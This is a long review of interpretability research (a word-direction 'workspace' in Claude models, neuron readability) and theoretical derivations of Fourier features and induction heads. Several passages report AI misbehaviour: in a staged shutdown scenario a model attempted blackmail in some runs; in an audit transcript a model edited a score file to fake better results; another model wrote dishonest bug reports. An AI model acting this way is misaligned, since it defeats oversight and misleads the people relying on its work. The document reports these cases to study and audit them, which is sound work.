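Typically, about 25 of the word directions are noticeably active at once. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as everything that combinations of a small number of these directions can express. It accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in the stream. Its contents are meaningful from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Before that the readouts are mostly noise, and afterwards they mostly show the next token.

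For "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens on Claude Opus 4.5 shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. This shows the order of the steps but not how the model gets from 4 and 17 to 21, which the helix and the rules are meant to explain.

### From spider to ant

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the stream lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions, then swapped the two amounts and changed nothing else. The model then answered 6.

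They repeated this on 50 questions with a known intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's first choice in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the animals, the intermediate step, took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has worked out the number. If the "spider" direction already contained some of "8", exchanging it for "ant" would change the answer directly, without any second step, and both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

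Another experiment tested whether the word directions matter more than the rest of the stream. For each intermediate concept, the researchers averaged the model's activity over prompts that implied it in different ways, then split this average into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically held only 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, and this fell to 6% when the researchers also held the concept's J-space activity at its original level to stop the remainder from affecting it.

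A shared workspace should also let many operations use the same content. The researchers made the same swap of "France" for "China" in several prompts, and the model then gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures involved words that were already weak in the lens. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that don't match their words.

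Some intermediate results are plans for later words. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight", and the model's next line ended in "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead. The word before the rhyme also changed, so the planned rhyme had influenced the words leading up to it.

### What works without the J-space

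A language model does much of its work without using the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped the name of the language in the J-space. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model identified the language as French, and when they asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence in the middle of the Spanish text.

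An experiment on line length gave a similar result. To continue a passage with line breaks placed correctly, the model has to keep track of how many characters a line contains. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of that number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The model has the information in all three cases, but apparently brings it into the J-space only when a question requires it.

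The researchers also removed most of the J-space at once by deleting the ten most active word directions at every position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a text hardly changed. Accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell to almost zero when the deletion covered a wide range of layers. Performance on translation, summarizing and writing sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning, presumably because it could then write down results that it would otherwise have kept in the J-space.

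It is not obvious in advance which of the two groups a task belongs to. One-step fact recall held up in some tests, but TriviaQA, a quiz that mostly requires recall, was among the tasks on which performance fell. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict whether a given computation will use the J-space.

### One workspace or many useful patterns?

Anthropic published invited comments on the work from outside experts as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They also connect it with Claude's mistaken account of how it adds. If a model can report only what is in the J-space, it may have to invent an explanation for anything it does elsewhere,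 as people sometimes do. They stress that the evidence for this is still thin.

Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness are more cautious about the word "workspace". Butlin and colleagues separate three claims:

- The model has a set of representations that it can report and use flexibly.
- These representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what effects it has.
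- The stream has the full structure that the brain theory describes, including separate specialized modules that all receive its contents.

They consider the evidence strong for the first claim but inconclusive for the second. The lens selects directions only by their influence on later words, so the directions might have little else in common. Some could be used for arithmetic and others for creative writing, through separate mechanisms that hardly affect each other.

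There is some evidence of shared mechanisms. Gurnee and colleagues identified a group of attention heads, 1% of those in the relevant layers, that copy J-space directions between positions unusually strongly and faithfully. In one experiment they inserted a word's direction while the model read the prompt, then asked whether it detected an inserted thought. The model named the right word in 54% of trials, but in only 9% after they switched off these heads. Switching off random heads did not reduce its success rate. Butlin and colleagues reply that the heads' scores are averages, so each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space.

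A unified workspace should also have a limited capacity. When Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words, about six of them appeared in the lens at any point, and only one or two within a single layer. But after it read a few animal words, nearly all 80 animal words on the researchers' list became active, including ones it had not yet read. A few colour words then cleared them out. The workspace can therefore hold many words at once, but only from a few topics. Butlin and colleagues add that the lens can detect only concepts with a one-token name, so a count based on it may miss some of the workspace's contents.

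On the third claim, Gurnee and colleagues say they have not found separate modules. The brain's workspace also depends on signals that loop back through the same circuits, whereas information in a transformer passes through the layers once for each token.

### A partial replication

The third commentary is by Neel Nanda, who now leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. He is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives an imperfect view of it. He takes no strong position on whether this memory resembles a global workspace.

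He and two junior colleagues repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He says they replicated the core claims, but the detailed results were mixed. Swapping a word changed the model's reports only weakly. The multilingual experiments worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

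The result for questions with an intermediate step matters most because the spider experiment used such a question. In Qwen, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. The direction for "Paris" might be roughly the direction for "France" plus one for "capital city". Swapping France for another country would then change the capital without a separate reasoning step. The difference in depth that Gurnee and colleagues measured is evidence against this explanation in Claude, but the Qwen experiment could not rule it out in Qwen.

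Nanda also has doubts about experiments in which the model writes long answers. In one staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early on. When the researchers deleted the directions for these and related words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. Nanda points out that deleting the directions may just prevent the model from writing such words, which would change the rest of its reasoning, though he expects some of the effect is real.

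### A theory of the brain as a guide

Anthropic did not design or program the J-space, according to its summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026). Nothing in a transformer's architecture sets aside part of the stream for words that the model might use later. The J-space already exists in the base model, before the further training that turns the model into an assistant, so learning to predict text is enough to produce it. Gurnee and colleagues don't know when it appears during text-prediction training.

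It is less clear whether anyone predicted the workspace. Unlike the discovery of the Fourier algorithm, the search for it began with a hypothesis, but that hypothesis came from neuroscience rather than the training setup. Gurnee and colleagues write that it was not obvious that language models should have a workspace, given how much their architecture differs from the brain. Butlin and colleagues say that neither they nor the Anthropic team expected the results.

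Nanda says he already suspected that something like it existed. He argues that a transformer needs intermediate results to answer multi-step questions, and that the residual stream must carry them because it is the only route from one layer to the next. If many circuits produce and read the same concept, it is efficient to represent that concept with a consistent direction, just as a program works better when its parts share a standard format. Someone could have used this argument to predict shared directions for concepts before training any model, but Nanda was surprised by how well the directions align with output words. He also set out the argument after reading a draft of the paper, which makes it closer to an explanation after the fact than a prediction.

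Researchers guided by a theory tend to describe what they find in its terms. The study's design gives some protection against this. Gurnee and colleagues chose the directions only for their connection to words, so the later tests of reasoning and flexible use could have failed.

They also derived a new prediction, that if a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there. They trained Haiku 4.5 on tasks interrupted by requests to reflect, and updated its weights only on the reflections, which drew on ethical principles. They then tested it, without interruptions, on reports about software bugs that an agent had fabricated. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22 but did not change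 the original model's score. Nanda was impressed by the training method but thinks other theories could have suggested it too.

### How readable are single neurons?

The lens reads directions that are spread over many neurons. Interpretability researchers long considered single neurons too confusing to study because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained other networks, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts.

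Nick Cammarata, who helped establish this view, now argues that it was mostly wrong. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, he attributes the early evidence to flawed architectures and weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image model, were easy to interpret. He reports that 99% to 100% are easy to interpret when the model has newer architectural features but the same size and training data.

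Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs started with one job and expanded from there. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". Because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", the combination might seem arbitrary to anyone who saw only the finished neuron. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted a neuron's large positive and large negative activity as separate cases. He estimates that about 90% of these cases have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

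Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. He acknowledges that the percentages depend on how much weak activity is counted and on what counts as one job. Allowing for outward growth makes it easier to call a longer chain of loosely related uses a single job, so the estimate needs a test that doesn't rely on the researcher's sense of which uses belong together.

His colleagues provide some tests of this kind. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, its loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons, and the researchers checked what another model could do with them:

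- It could tell text that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- It could imitate a neuron's strong activity well enough to repair 73% of the repairable damage from removing that neuron.
- It could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The second and third tests are more demanding than the first, because the description "Colorado" would distinguish most text about Colorado from random text even if the neuron responded to every mountain state. The results are strongest when a neuron is most active, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have several unrelated functions. Goodfire's business depends on making models interpretable, so it has an interest in concluding that they are.

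Even correctly labeling every neuron would not be enough to explain the model's algorithms. Nikankin and colleagues could label 91% of the important neurons in arithmetic, but it remains unclear whether those neurons carry out an angle-adding procedure. A similar problem arises in the J-space, where Gurnee and colleagues found that the MLP layers amplify word directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, but amplify the output directions of single neurons about as much as random ones. A list of neurons could therefore be easy to understand and still leave out the combinations that carry intermediate results.

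In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team at Google DeepMind had given up complete understanding as its immediate goal and was moving from ambitious reverse engineering to work that it can test against concrete safety goals. Gurnee and colleagues also put their lens to practical use, on transcripts from the pre-release safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" while the model typed the false values. Gurnee and colleagues consider the lens a useful addition to an auditor's tools but don't claim that watching the J-space is enough, because a harmful behaviour that training has made automatic might bypass it.

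## Deriving the mechanism from the training setup by theory

Researchers found most of the mechanisms described so far by examining trained networks. Theorists instead start from the training setup and calculate what training will produce. Interpretability researchers had found Fourier features and induction heads before anyone derived them, so these derivations are retrodictions. They can still show which parts of the setup lead to the mechanism, and theorists have used several of them to make new predictions about when, and in what order, the mechanism's parts appear.

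### Why the largest margin favours circles

Many different networks could add modulo 113 without a mistake. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) explains why training should favor those that use circles. The explanation relies on a network's margin, which is the smallest gap, across all examples in a dataset, between the logit of the correct answer and the highest logit among the wrong ones. Scaling up all the weights widens every gap, so margins are only comparable between networks whose weights have the same overall size. Wei and colleagues had proved in 2019, for a broad class of networks, that as the penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero, the networks with the lowest penalized loss approach the largest possible margin.

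Morwani and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs instead of applying ReLU. Each neuron has three lists of weights, u and v for the two numbers and w for the answers. It adds this amount to the logit of candidate c:

(u_a + v_b)² w_c

The proof has three steps:

1. Replace the smallest gap with the average gap over all sums and wrong answers. This average splits into a separate contribution from each neuron.
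2. Find the neurons that contribute most for their size.
3. Combine such neurons so that every gap is equal. The smallest gap then equals the average gap. No other network can do better, because a larger smallest gap would require a larger average.

The best neurons in step 2 have a single frequency. When we expand the square, only the term 2u_a v_b w_c helps, since u_a² and v_b² each depend on one number and cancel out in the average. If we write u, v and w as sums of waves, each frequency contributes in proportion to the product of its strengths in the three lists. If a frequency gets a share s of the neuron's squared weight, spread evenly over the lists, this product is proportional to s^1.5. Putting all the squared weight into one frequency therefore gives a relative total of 1, while splitting it equally between two gives 2 × 0.5^1.5, or about 0.71.

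Step 3 adds the other frequencies. On the seven-hour clock used earlier, frequency 1 alone puts the correct answer 0.38 ahead of its nearest rivals. Dividing the same total strength between frequencies 1 and 2 raises the lead to 0.80, and dividing it among all three raises it to 1.17, because all the wrong answers then score the same. Morwani and colleagues prove that with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, where p is the modulus, every network with the largest margin uses all the frequencies, and each neuron uses only one. For p = 113, the proof requires at least 448 neurons, and there are 56 frequencies.

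The transformer that Nanda and colleagues examined used only five frequencies, but it has a different architecture. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with a single hidden layer and no trained embedding do learn nearly every frequency. The theorem therefore explains why waves appear, but not why a transformer uses only a few of them.

The proof also needs some unusual assumptions. The network trains on the whole addition table, so there are no unseen sums and no grokking. The penalty adds up the cubes of the neurons' sizes, so dividing a given output strength among many neurons doesn't change it. Under the usual penalty on squares, dividing it would increase the penalty. The theorem also describes the best possible network without proving that gradient descent will reach it. Morwani and colleagues tested this by experiment, and their trained networks approached the predicted margin,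 with weights of the predicted form. They also showed that accuracy alone does not force a network to use circles, by constructing one that gets every sum right without single-frequency neurons, though with a smaller margin.

Morwani and colleagues present their work as an explanation of what Nanda and colleagues found. They also derive the group representations that Chughtai and colleagues reported for other groups. That result concerns which representations appear in the weights, so it doesn't settle the later dispute over whether such networks multiply matrices or test for cosets.

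### Which frequency wins in each neuron

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* derives how the weights move during training, again for a network whose neurons square their inputs and which is trained on the whole table. It assumes very small initial weights and gradient flow, the limit in which update steps become infinitely small. At first the network gives all answers almost equal probability, so the neurons hardly affect one another. During this stage, reducing the ordinary loss is nearly the same as increasing the average margin, which recovers the first step of the previous proof without the unusual penalty.

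Within a neuron, the frequencies also develop separately. Let α be a frequency's strength in the input weights and β its strength in the output weights. Let D be the mismatch between their phases, which is zero when the output phase is twice the input phase. Then, approximately,

dα/dt = 2p αβ cos D

dβ/dt = p α² cos D

and training pulls D towards zero. A better match speeds up growth, and larger strengths speed up both growth and matching.

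A small lead can therefore become decisive. Suppose that two frequencies in one neuron already have matching phases and that α² = 2β² for each. The equations then reduce to dβ/dt = 2pβ². If one frequency starts at β = 0.0010 and the other at 0.0009, the second has reached only 0.008 when the first reaches 0.1, so a lead of about 10% has become twelvefold. The paper proves that if all the frequencies in a neuron start equally strong, the one with the smallest initial phase mismatch comes to dominate.

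The frequencies had seemed the hardest detail to predict, since nothing in the setup favours one over another before the random draws. Under these assumptions, anyone who knows the draws can calculate which frequency each neuron will learn. But the calculation assumes the single-frequency pattern that researchers had already seen in trained networks. The theorems cover only early training, and the paper's account of grokking comes from experiments.

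The same analysis reveals a flaw in the finished solution. If the network uses the same weights for both inputs and has neurons at all frequencies with evenly spread phases, it raises the logit of a + b, but also raises those of a + a and b + b by half as much. For 5 + 4 on the seven-hour clock, the correct answer is 2, but the logits of 3 and 1 also rise. The network still answers correctly, and larger weights make the probabilities of 3 and 1 negligible after softmax.

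### The order in which features appear

Theories of learning order existed before anyone reverse engineered these networks. Simon and colleagues trace one line of work to a 2014 paper by Saxe and colleagues on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions. A deep linear network can only learn to multiply its input by a matrix. The matrix splits into independent components of different strengths, and under suitable starting conditions the network learns the stronger components before the weaker ones.

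A single component shows why. Suppose two weights have to multiply to a target strength s, and both start at the same small value. Under gradient flow their product m grows at the rate

dm/dt = 2m(s − m)

If m starts at 0.001, a component with s = 4 is half learned at time 1.04 and one with s = 1 at time 3.45. When the strong component is half learned, the weak one is still below 1% of its target. The theory gave the order and timing of learning, but it revealed no unknown algorithm, because the components come from standard linear algebra.

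*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to two-layer networks that can be nonlinear. All the neurons start out dormant, with tiny weights. Each turns towards whatever would best reduce the remaining error, and its "utility" measures how well its output matches that error. Neurons with higher utility grow faster. When one becomes large enough to affect the output, it joins the active neurons, which adjust together until the loss stops falling. This changes the remaining error, so the dormant neurons turn towards something else. The loss therefore falls in steps, with a plateau before the network learns each new feature.

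In the networks that they use for modular addition, a neuron's output grows with the cube of its size. If its utility U stayed constant, a neuron of initial size r would become active at time

(1/r − 1) / 3U

A neuron that starts at size 0.01 with utility 0.5 therefore becomes active at time 66, and one with utility 0.25 at time 132. For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues derive that the network learns frequencies in order of their strength in the code that represents the numbers. If the code for each number is a single 1 among zeros, all frequencies are equally strong and this rule does not determine the order.

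The Fourier features were already known, and Kunin and colleagues cite that earlier discovery as motivation. Their rule for the order in which the network learns the features is new, and they describe it as the first theoretical account of that order. Their proof that the step-by-step approximation matches gradient flow covers only one simple kind of linear network, though the approximation agrees with experiments on several others.

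### Nineteen numbers and an induction head

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derive induction heads in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* using a task in which the input lists N items, each followed by its label, and then repeats one item. The network must give that item's label. They first trained an ordinary two-layer attention-only transformer on a task of this kind and read the induction circuit from its weights. They then designed a simplified transformer that keeps each layer's output separate instead of adding it to a shared stream.

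Their main theorem comes from symmetry. The items and labels are random vectors with no preferred direction. If we rotate all of them together, the training distribution stays the same, so the average gradient must also stay the same. A matrix unchanged by every rotation can only scale vectors, so a single number describes it. Applying this argument to each block of the weights, allowing for a fixed link between the positions of items and labels, leaves 19 numbers in all. The weights start at zero and every update has this form, so 19 numbers describe the weights throughout training, even though the network has 114,688 weights when the vectors have 64 dimensions.

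Three of the 19 dominate at the end:

- α, which makes each label attend to the item just before it;
- β, which makes the repeated item attend to the label whose item matches it;
- γ, which makes the network output the label it has found.

Together, these three form an induction head. When Muşat and colleagues let only these three change, the loss fell in almost the same way, but slightly earlier. They observed that these three are enough but did not prove it. The theorem alone does not rule out training settling on some other combination of the 19.

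For a network in which only these three numbers can change, they prove that γ grows first, then β, then α. At the start attention is even, so the network averages everything it has read. The correct label's share of this average is proportional to 1/N, which gives γ a weak but useful signal. β also depends on an equally diluted record of which item came before each label, so its signal is proportional to 1/N². Once β and γ have grown, α gets a much stronger signal. The total time grows as N², so for long lists, doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples it. Experiments in the same simplified setting matched these results.

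The clamping experiments of Singh and colleagues had already separated an induction circuit into three similar parts, and Muşat and colleagues built their model around a circuit they had just found in a trained network. The theory therefore explains a mechanism that was already known. The order of the parts and the quadratic time are predictions that could have been wrong. Proving both requires further assumptions, including that all the vectors are perpendicular and that the question always concerns the last pair.

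### Forecasting when induction heads form

Language models learn from text, which lacks the symmetry of random vectors. Aoyama and colleagues therefore fitted a formula to measurements. They trained small GPT-2-style models on web text, varying the batch size B (the number of texts per update) and the context size C (the number of tokens in each text). They also used checkpoints from the Pythia models. The number of updates before induction heads begin to form is approximately

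U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

For B = 16 and C = 1024, the numerator is about 574,000, 16^0.37 is about 2.79 and 1024^0.62 is about 73.5, so the formula gives roughly 2,800 updates. Each update covers 16 × 1024 = 16,384 tokens, so 2,800 updates cover about 46 million tokens.

Larger batches shorten the wait measured in updates but lengthen it measured in tokens. Doubling B reduces the number of updates by 23% and increases the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling C reduces updates by 35% and increases tokens by 30%.

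The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters and updates of about 500 tokens to 2 million tokens. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the number of tokens equals U × B × C and both numbers are calculated with the same known values of B and C. But the timing was also very similar when the researchers repeated six of the configurations with other random seeds. Model size had no significant effect.

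Muşat and colleagues' theorem seems to contradict this formula, since a longer context delays induction heads in their task. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another study. In ordinary text, a longer context provides more tokens per update and more repeated pairs, but it also makes the right earlier token harder to find. In Muşat and colleagues' task, the network answers one question per list, whatever the list's length, and each update averages over all possible data, so a longer list only makes the right item harder to find.

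Aoyama and colleagues also studied which data produce induction heads at all. They generated text from the word-pair statistics of web text and controlled two quantities:

- Frequency: the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token, as the second A does in A B … A.
- Reliability: how often B then follows again.

They trained 60 models with different combinations. The fitted boundary, at which the best head reaches a prefix-matching score of one half, is

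reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

B has to follow about 20% of the time if half the tokens are repeats, and about 48% of the time if 5% are. Reliability matters more than the total number of repeated pairs. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 but not with the values reversed, although 9% of the tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases.

Repetition alone did not always produce induction heads. In artificial data where each token was independent of the one before it, apart from the imposed repetitions, no head passed the prefix-matching test even when frequency and reliability were both 0.9. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only in data with a Zipf distribution and groups of words that behave alike.

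The timing formula makes a real forecast, because a developer could use it before starting a run and it could turn out to be wrong. The forecast is conditional, however, and the formula's three constants come from finished runs rather than from a derivation. A different vocabulary would probably change them. Aoyama and colleagues trained models of up to 350 million parameters themselves and relied on existing checkpoints for the larger ones.

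### Closer to an advance prediction

Researchers had already observed the mechanism in each of these derivations. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) describes this as the usual pattern in the field. The networks are too complicated and the data too messy for most precise predictions, so researchers start from a system that works and explore. Nguyen writes that successful results typically come from experiments rather than from confirming a prediction.

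Some work comes closer to predicting a mechanism in advance. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* first showed by construction that an attention layer can perform a gradient descent step, then found the same mechanism in trained networks. But the proof that gives a reason to expect training to produce this step came a year later.

Simon and colleagues mention two further cases. In the first, neuroscientists had proposed that the brain encodes sensory signals with as little redundancy as possible, which in the 1990s helped to explain why some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges. Convolutional networks, which process images, also learn edge detectors. Someone could have predicted this from the theory, but edge detectors were already known from brains, and they are only the first stage of what an image network computes. In the second case, theorists assume that image-generating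 diffusion models favour local structure, and from this they accurately calculate the models' behaviour. But they can do this without describing the internal steps that produce the behaviour, just as the circuit-efficiency theory could predict "ungrokking" without predicting Fourier features.

### The case for a theory of averages

Simon and colleagues expect theory to go much further. They think the obstacle is that networks are complex, not that they are hard to observe. Researchers can record every weight and gradient and easily repeat an experiment, which few other sciences allow. But an enormous number of weights affect one another, and real data are hard to describe simply. Simon and colleagues consider it "all but hopeless" to follow the individual weights of a large model, and propose that theory describe aggregate quantities instead, just as physicists can calculate a gas's pressure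 without following its molecules.

One example is sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss around the current weights. For a single weight w with loss ½sw², the sharpness is s, and each update of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηs, where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.1, a sharpness of 19 gives a factor of −0.9, so w changes sign at each update but gets closer to zero. A sharpness of 21 gives −1.1, so w moves further from zero each time. The threshold between the two is 2/η, which is 20 here. When researchers train ordinary networks on the full dataset at every update, the sharpness typically climbs to about 2/η and then stays near it. Theorists can explain much of why it stays there, but not yet why it climbs in realistic networks.

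Simon and colleagues give several other reasons for optimism. Some simplified networks have exact solutions, like the linear ones above. Very wide networks are easier to analyse, and the scale of their outputs determines whether their internal features change during training or stay almost fixed. The loss of large models falls along a smooth curve as their size and data grow. A theory of how settings should change with width lets engineers tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Different architectures often reach similar results. For example, diffusion models with different designs can produce nearly identical images from the same random noise.

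They also answer common objections. Decades of work have not produced a complete theory, but deep learning became successful only recently, and researchers now have far more to measure. Language models are much more complicated than anything the theory covers, but partial theories already help people train them. They give three replies to the suggestion that AI will explain itself before people do: theory is useful now, expert humans will probably remain involved in the work, and people can oversee AI better if they have a theory they can read.

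No theory can reliably calculate how quickly a realistic model's loss will fall as the model grows, given its data and architecture. Nor is there a general framework for networks that are both deep and nonlinear. Simon and colleagues also accept that a theory of averages would be too low-level to explain by itself what a network's parts mean. They compare such a theory to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. In their plan, interpretability researchers find phenomena such as induction heads and Fourier features and theorists then explain them, so the theory would mostly account for mechanisms after they are found rather than predict them.

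### Could some opacity be irreducible?

Stein and Raidl draw a less hopeful conclusion from the same complexity. They identify three properties that neural network training shares with complex systems in nature: sensitivity to initial conditions, feedback, and sensitivity to context (here, the training data).

Stein and Raidl's point about initialization concerns the recipe for drawing the initial weights more than the exact values. Experts often can't foresee what a small change to the recipe will do. Stein and Raidl call the missing ability "pragmatic understanding", which means recognizing the rough consequences of a choice without calculating them exactly. Sensitivity to data creates the same problem. In experiments on curriculum learning, where a network sees easy examples before hard ones, the order of the examples changed how fast training converged and how well the network generalized.

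Feedback makes training difficult to solve mathematically. The gradient depends on all the weights, so every change to a weight alters the conditions for the next change. Stein and Raidl compare this to predators and prey. The number of prey limits how many hunts succeed, and each successful hunt reduces the number of prey. They suggest that feedback may be one reason researchers lack a usable theory of how individual weights move in realistic networks. Without such a theory, researchers have to generalize from experiments, with the usual risks of biased designs, vague concepts and misused statistics.

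Networks learn through these properties, so removing them would change how learning works. Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity "may be irreducible", and that researchers might have no realistic hope of reducing it unless they build interpretable systems from the start.

The argument gives good reasons to expect difficulty, but it doesn't show that the difficulty is permanent. A system with feedback can still have a simple description at a coarser level. In Stein and Raidl's own example, biologists can describe the sizes of the predator and prey populations mathematically without following each animal. The weights in the model of Muşat and colleagues also affect one another at every update, yet 19 numbers describe them. Sensitivity to initial conditions can have a simple description too. In the modular addition analysis, tiny differences decide which frequency wins, but they do so by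 a rule that can be stated in one sentence.

These counterexamples come from very simple networks, so they don't show that the same is possible for a large language model. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest looking for the right level of coarse-graining, which is close to what Simon and colleagues recommend. The remaining disagreement is about how much such a description can capture. The formula of Aoyama and colleagues covers real language models and needs only two numbers from the training setup, but it doesn't describe how an induction head finds the token it copies.

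## Does understanding training amount to understanding the network? The arguments

Theorists have mostly derived mechanisms that were already known, and nobody has offered a derivation for most of what large models do. Many people conclude that understanding how to train a network does not amount to understanding the network. The discoveries support some versions of this claim much better than others.

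### What follows from the discoveries

The inference runs as follows:

1. The researchers who trained these networks knew the whole training setup.
2. They did not know what mechanism the network had learned.
3. If knowing the setup were enough to know the mechanism, they would have known the mechanism.
4. Therefore, knowing the setup is not enough to know the mechanism.

The argument is valid, and modular arithmetic is a good example. Power and colleagues had the code and could list every problem in the data, but they did not work out the network's algorithm.

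The training setup determines the trained network, but researchers can know the setup without knowing everything about the network it produces. Similarly, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, and people who know the rules still don't know the answer. The inference is therefore about what researchers had worked out, and doesn't show that nobody could have worked out more.

The developers of a language model probably don't know the whole setup. They have the training text, but no one could read it all. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, make a similar point about images, arguing that someone could listen to the contents and label of every image in a dataset and still not grasp the whole. So when a mechanism in a language model surprises its developers, they may not have known what was in the data. This differs from the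 ignorance in modular addition, where the data was fully known.

People often draw stronger conclusions from the same cases, and these need further support:

| Conclusion | What it needs besides the discoveries |
|---|---|
| A gap existed in these cases | Nothing |
| The gap is large in the most advanced models | Evidence from those models |
| The gap will last | A reason why neither theory nor the study of trained networks will close it |
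| The gap is dangerous | A reason to expect harmful mechanisms, and to expect that tests of behaviour would miss them |

### The recipe as the understanding worth having

Lillicrap and Kording accept that a gap exists but think the training setup is the better thing to study. They write that nobody can say how a trained network tells a cat from a dog, but a few pages of code describe how to make such a network. Students can learn to understand the code and then adapt it to new problems. Someone who has only the trained weights can do little except run the network on the task it already performs.

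They expect the trained network to stay hard to describe because what it has learned may not be compressible. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, although 255,168 different games are possible. Nobody knows a short list of rules for playing Go well, and any short list would leave out a lot that could improve play. Recognizing objects is more like Go, because the world is full of particular facts. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. A network that knows such facts has to learn them from the data.

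*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) describes a related view in neuroscience, that the architecture, objective and learning algorithm describe a network compactly, and its specific computations emerge from them. The review points out that the dataset is not compact.

The compressibility argument is more convincing for facts than for procedures. A language model may have to store a million separate facts but use only a few methods to look them up. Induction heads work on tokens the model has never seen together, so they can be described briefly without listing the facts the model has stored.

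Lillicrap and Kording also suggest that a useful description of trained networks would let people write a powerful network directly, without training it. Induction heads pass a small version of this test, since *The Transformer Cookbook* explains how to construct them by hand, but nobody can write a whole language model that way. Simon and colleagues rely on a comparison with gases when they argue for a theory of averages. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this comparison helps, at least for brains, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose traces of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of its whole history.

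### Gears and atoms

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, answer "No" to the title question of *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* (2025). They recall that in 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem. A partner at the firm who had made the same claim to the Senate later admitted, when pressed, that it wasn't true.

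Yudkowsky and Soares think knowledge of weights, activations and gradient descent is too low-level to explain why a model did something its developers didn't expect. Similarly, someone who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels on the same axle turn at different speeds wants an explanation in terms of gears. An answer about quantum fields would be useless to them even if it were correct.

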